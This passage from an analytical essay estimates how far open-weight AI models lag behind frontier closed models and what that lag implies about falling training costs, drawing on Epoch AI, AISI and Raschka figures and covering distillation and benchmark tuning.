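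Epoch AI considers it implausible that DeepSeek hid V3's true training cost, as some people suspected. The larger problem is that the published figure leaves out costs it was never meant to cover, such as earlier research and trial runs. SemiAnalysis adds data and salaries to the list, and points out that Anthropic would not have had to raise billions if training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been its only expense. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open model, gives an example of the trial runs involved. To choose a single setting for one stage of training, the developers ran four versions in parallel, on 256 chips each, for 36 hours.

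Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and guesses that the major American companies had two to three times as many. If R is this ratio of chips, costs would have had to fall only 2-fold to 7-fold a year to produce a lag of 7 to 10 months.

DeepSeek's record fits either a slow or a fast fall in costs, depending on whether R compares training bills or whole companies. The training bill would be the right measure if followers could skip the research. Epoch AI looked for signs of this in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI). A company that can learn from the frontier should need fewer experiments and use a larger share of its research computation for final training runs. MiniMax's accounts fit this prediction and Z.ai's don't, but final runs took less than half of research computation at both companies. The ratio of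 whole research budgets is therefore probably the better measure for developers near the frontier.

### Three ways to catch up with less computation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power to compete. The developer can invent better methods faster than the leader, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Anson Ho, who wrote the essay, asks whether each approach helps the developer more than it helps the leader. If it helps both equally, the tenfold gap remains.

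Ho doubts that developers with fewer chips can out-invent the leader. A shortage of chips pushes them towards efficient methods, and a risky idea that fails wastes less money in a small training run. But testing ideas takes computation, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. The Transformer and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of computation.

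Followers do copy leaders' methods. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold, an imitation of the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2, within seven months and with little public information about the original. RoseTTAFold used about half the computation but scored 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day it came out would need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

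Ho finds the third way the most promising. He guesses that training on a stronger model's outputs cuts the computation needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Such training doesn't take much data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But smaller copies lose more of the original's ability. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

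If outputs cut R from 10 to 2, a three-month lag implies a rate of 16-fold a year instead of 10,000-fold. This is therefore the only one of the three likely to change the calculation much.

### The lags of 2026

Raschka compares open-weight models with publicly available closed ones on an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps the same scale over time. He puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, but that includes the 29 days since Moonshot released the weights. The lag at release, which corresponds to T, was 64 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

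Even 64 days may overstate the lag. Willison (2026) notes in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October, which makes the lag 52 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above Claude Fable 5.1, the model that sets Raschka's date, on Artificial Analysis's main index, and below only Claude Opus 5.5.

Epoch AI's overall estimate is longer than the four-month average that Mozilla quotes. That average covers January to May 2026 and counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the lag is six months. At R = 10, this stricter test lowers the implied rate from 1,000-fold to 100-fold a year.

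Open models are further behind at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind Barry's estimate of a lag of six to seven months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that GLM-5.2, the best open model tested, was four months behind the frontier on short tasks. It was nearly seven months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

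The table shows the implied rates for a follower with a third or a tenth of the leader's money.

| Measurement | Lag | gf if R = 3 | gf if R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | 530 | 500,000 |
| Epoch AI, overall | 4 months | 27 | 1,000 |
| Epoch AI, overall, stricter test | 6 months | 9 | 100 |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo at release | 175 days | 10 | 120 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 months | 7 to 27 | 50 to 1,000 |
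| Barry, hacking | 6 to 7 months | 7 to 9 | 50 to 100 |

R is hard to estimate because developers rarely disclose what they spend on training. The closest public evidence is Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic's 2025 spending on computation with that of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, which would put R well above ten against either company alone. But this spending includes the cost of running models for customers, and the comparison doesn't cover Moonshot.

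Estimates of training computation exist for some slightly older models. In Epoch AI's data, an updated R1 from May 2025 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet 93 days after Sonnet's release, with an eighth of the training computation. That implies a fall of about 4,000-fold a year in computation alone. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 after 173 days with an eleventh of the computation, which implies a fall of about 170-fold a year, although the estimate of GPT-5's computation is speculative.

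These rates are too high to be real trends. Each pair involves two companies, and Mertens and colleagues found that some developers get far more out of their computation than others. If DeepSeek was several times as efficient as Anthropic in 2025, the formula turns that fixed difference into a yearly rate, which overstates the trend more when the lag is shorter.

The trend in the lag is also unclear. The basic model predicts longer lags when leaders' budgets grow faster than followers'. Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag did rise, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. But AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If that continued, the lag would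 soon end. Dborin, in *Prediction*, extrapolated a shrinking lag to zero on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

### Why followers catch up so quickly

We can also use the measured catch-up rates to calculate how large R could be for a given lag. If the follower's budget stays constant, R could be as large as g^T.

| Lag | Largest R if g = 10 | g = 30 | g = 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
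| 64 days | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| 6.5 months | 3.5 | 6.3 | 11 |
| 9 months | 5.6 | 13 | 28 |

If the cost of catching up falls at the fastest measured rate, the lag at hacking is consistent with the leader spending ten times as much as the follower. The last column also roughly describes a follower whose budget nearly triples each year while costs fall 30-fold. Kimi's 64-day lag is harder to explain, because Moonshot would need about half as much money as Anthropic.

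The true spending ratio may be smaller than it looks. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, so Moonshot had already paid for the most expensive part and perhaps needed only a modest sum for the last step. This doesn't fully explain the short lag, because Kimi K3 was itself only 95 days behind.

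Learning from the leader's outputs could account for the whole difference. With R cut from 10 to 2, Moonshot would need 74 days at g = 30. Moonshot had only 52 days between the release of Fable 5.1 and the launch of its own model, which is too short to train a new model of this size but could be enough to train an old one further. This doesn't show that Moonshot copied Fable 5.1, and it could have used outputs from earlier models. DeepSeek denies relying on competitors' outputs.

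Published methods are a weaker explanation for an unusually short lag. They lower costs for everyone, so the measured catch-up rates already include their effect. Those rates also partly include the effect of copying from outputs, because many of the models measured learned from stronger ones. Copying explains an unusually short lag only if today's followers copy more than earlier ones did.

There is good evidence that benchmarks understate how far behind followers are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. At R = 10, the private lag implies a rate of only 16-fold to 32-fold a year, which is close to Scher's estimates. Epoch AI also gave models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and open-weight models struggled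 even with the well-defined ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

However, Scher's rates come largely from public tests, so tuning to benchmarks inflates them as well. The private lag of 8 to 10 months should be paired with a g measured on private tests, which is probably lower. If g were 10, for example, a nine-month lag would allow a spending ratio of only 5.6. Tuning to benchmarks therefore explains why the lag looks so short, but it may not remove the conflict with a tenfold spending ratio.

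Raschka points out that leaders may also have had their models for some time before releasing them. If Anthropic had finished Fable 5.1 three months before its release, Kimi's true lag would be about five months, and the implied rate at R = 10 would drop from 500,000-fold to about 230-fold. But Moonshot also had its model before the public did, and only the difference between the two delays changes the lag. The true lag is therefore longer than the observed one only if leaders hold models back for longer than followers do.

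Training time makes the puzzle harder. If a new model takes about three months to train, a follower that is two months behind must have started training before the leader released its model. The follower was developing the same capability at about the same time with less money, whereas the basic model assumes that it waits for the leader's capability to become affordable.

Amazon, by contrast, can easily afford to spend as much as Anthropic, so for Ergo R could be 1 or less and T should be zero. The lag of nearly six months must then come from a late start, less experience or a decision not to spend more, so we can't use it to infer how fast costs fall.

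### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful new data would be full research costs for both developers in a matched pair, including experiments, failed runs and anything paid for other models' outputs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed some of these costs when they went public. Full accounts would show whether Moonshot's R is closer to 2 or to 20.

Completion dates would settle how much unreleased models matter. Leaders and followers would both have to report the day a finished model first reached a given score. Outside auditors could confirm that date from training records without the model being released.

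Tests with secret questions would measure the effect of tuning, but researchers would have to use the same questions to measure both the lag and the catch-up rate. They could keep old models available and run new tests on all of them, so that no developer could have prepared for the questions.

To isolate the effect of copying, researchers could compare capabilities that leaders sold to everyone with capabilities they kept to a few trusted customers. If followers took much longer to match the restricted ones, access to outputs would be an important part of the explanation. But leaders may restrict mainly their most expensive models, so the comparison would have to account for training cost.

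Finally, data on many followers with different budgets would test the formula. If waiting for lower costs explains the lags, a graph of T against ln R should be a rising line with a slope of 1 / ln(gf). A delay that affects every follower equally would raise the line, and a shortcut that cuts all their costs by the same factor would lower it, but neither would change the slope. A line through only Moonshot and Amazon would slope downward, because Amazon is richer but further behind.
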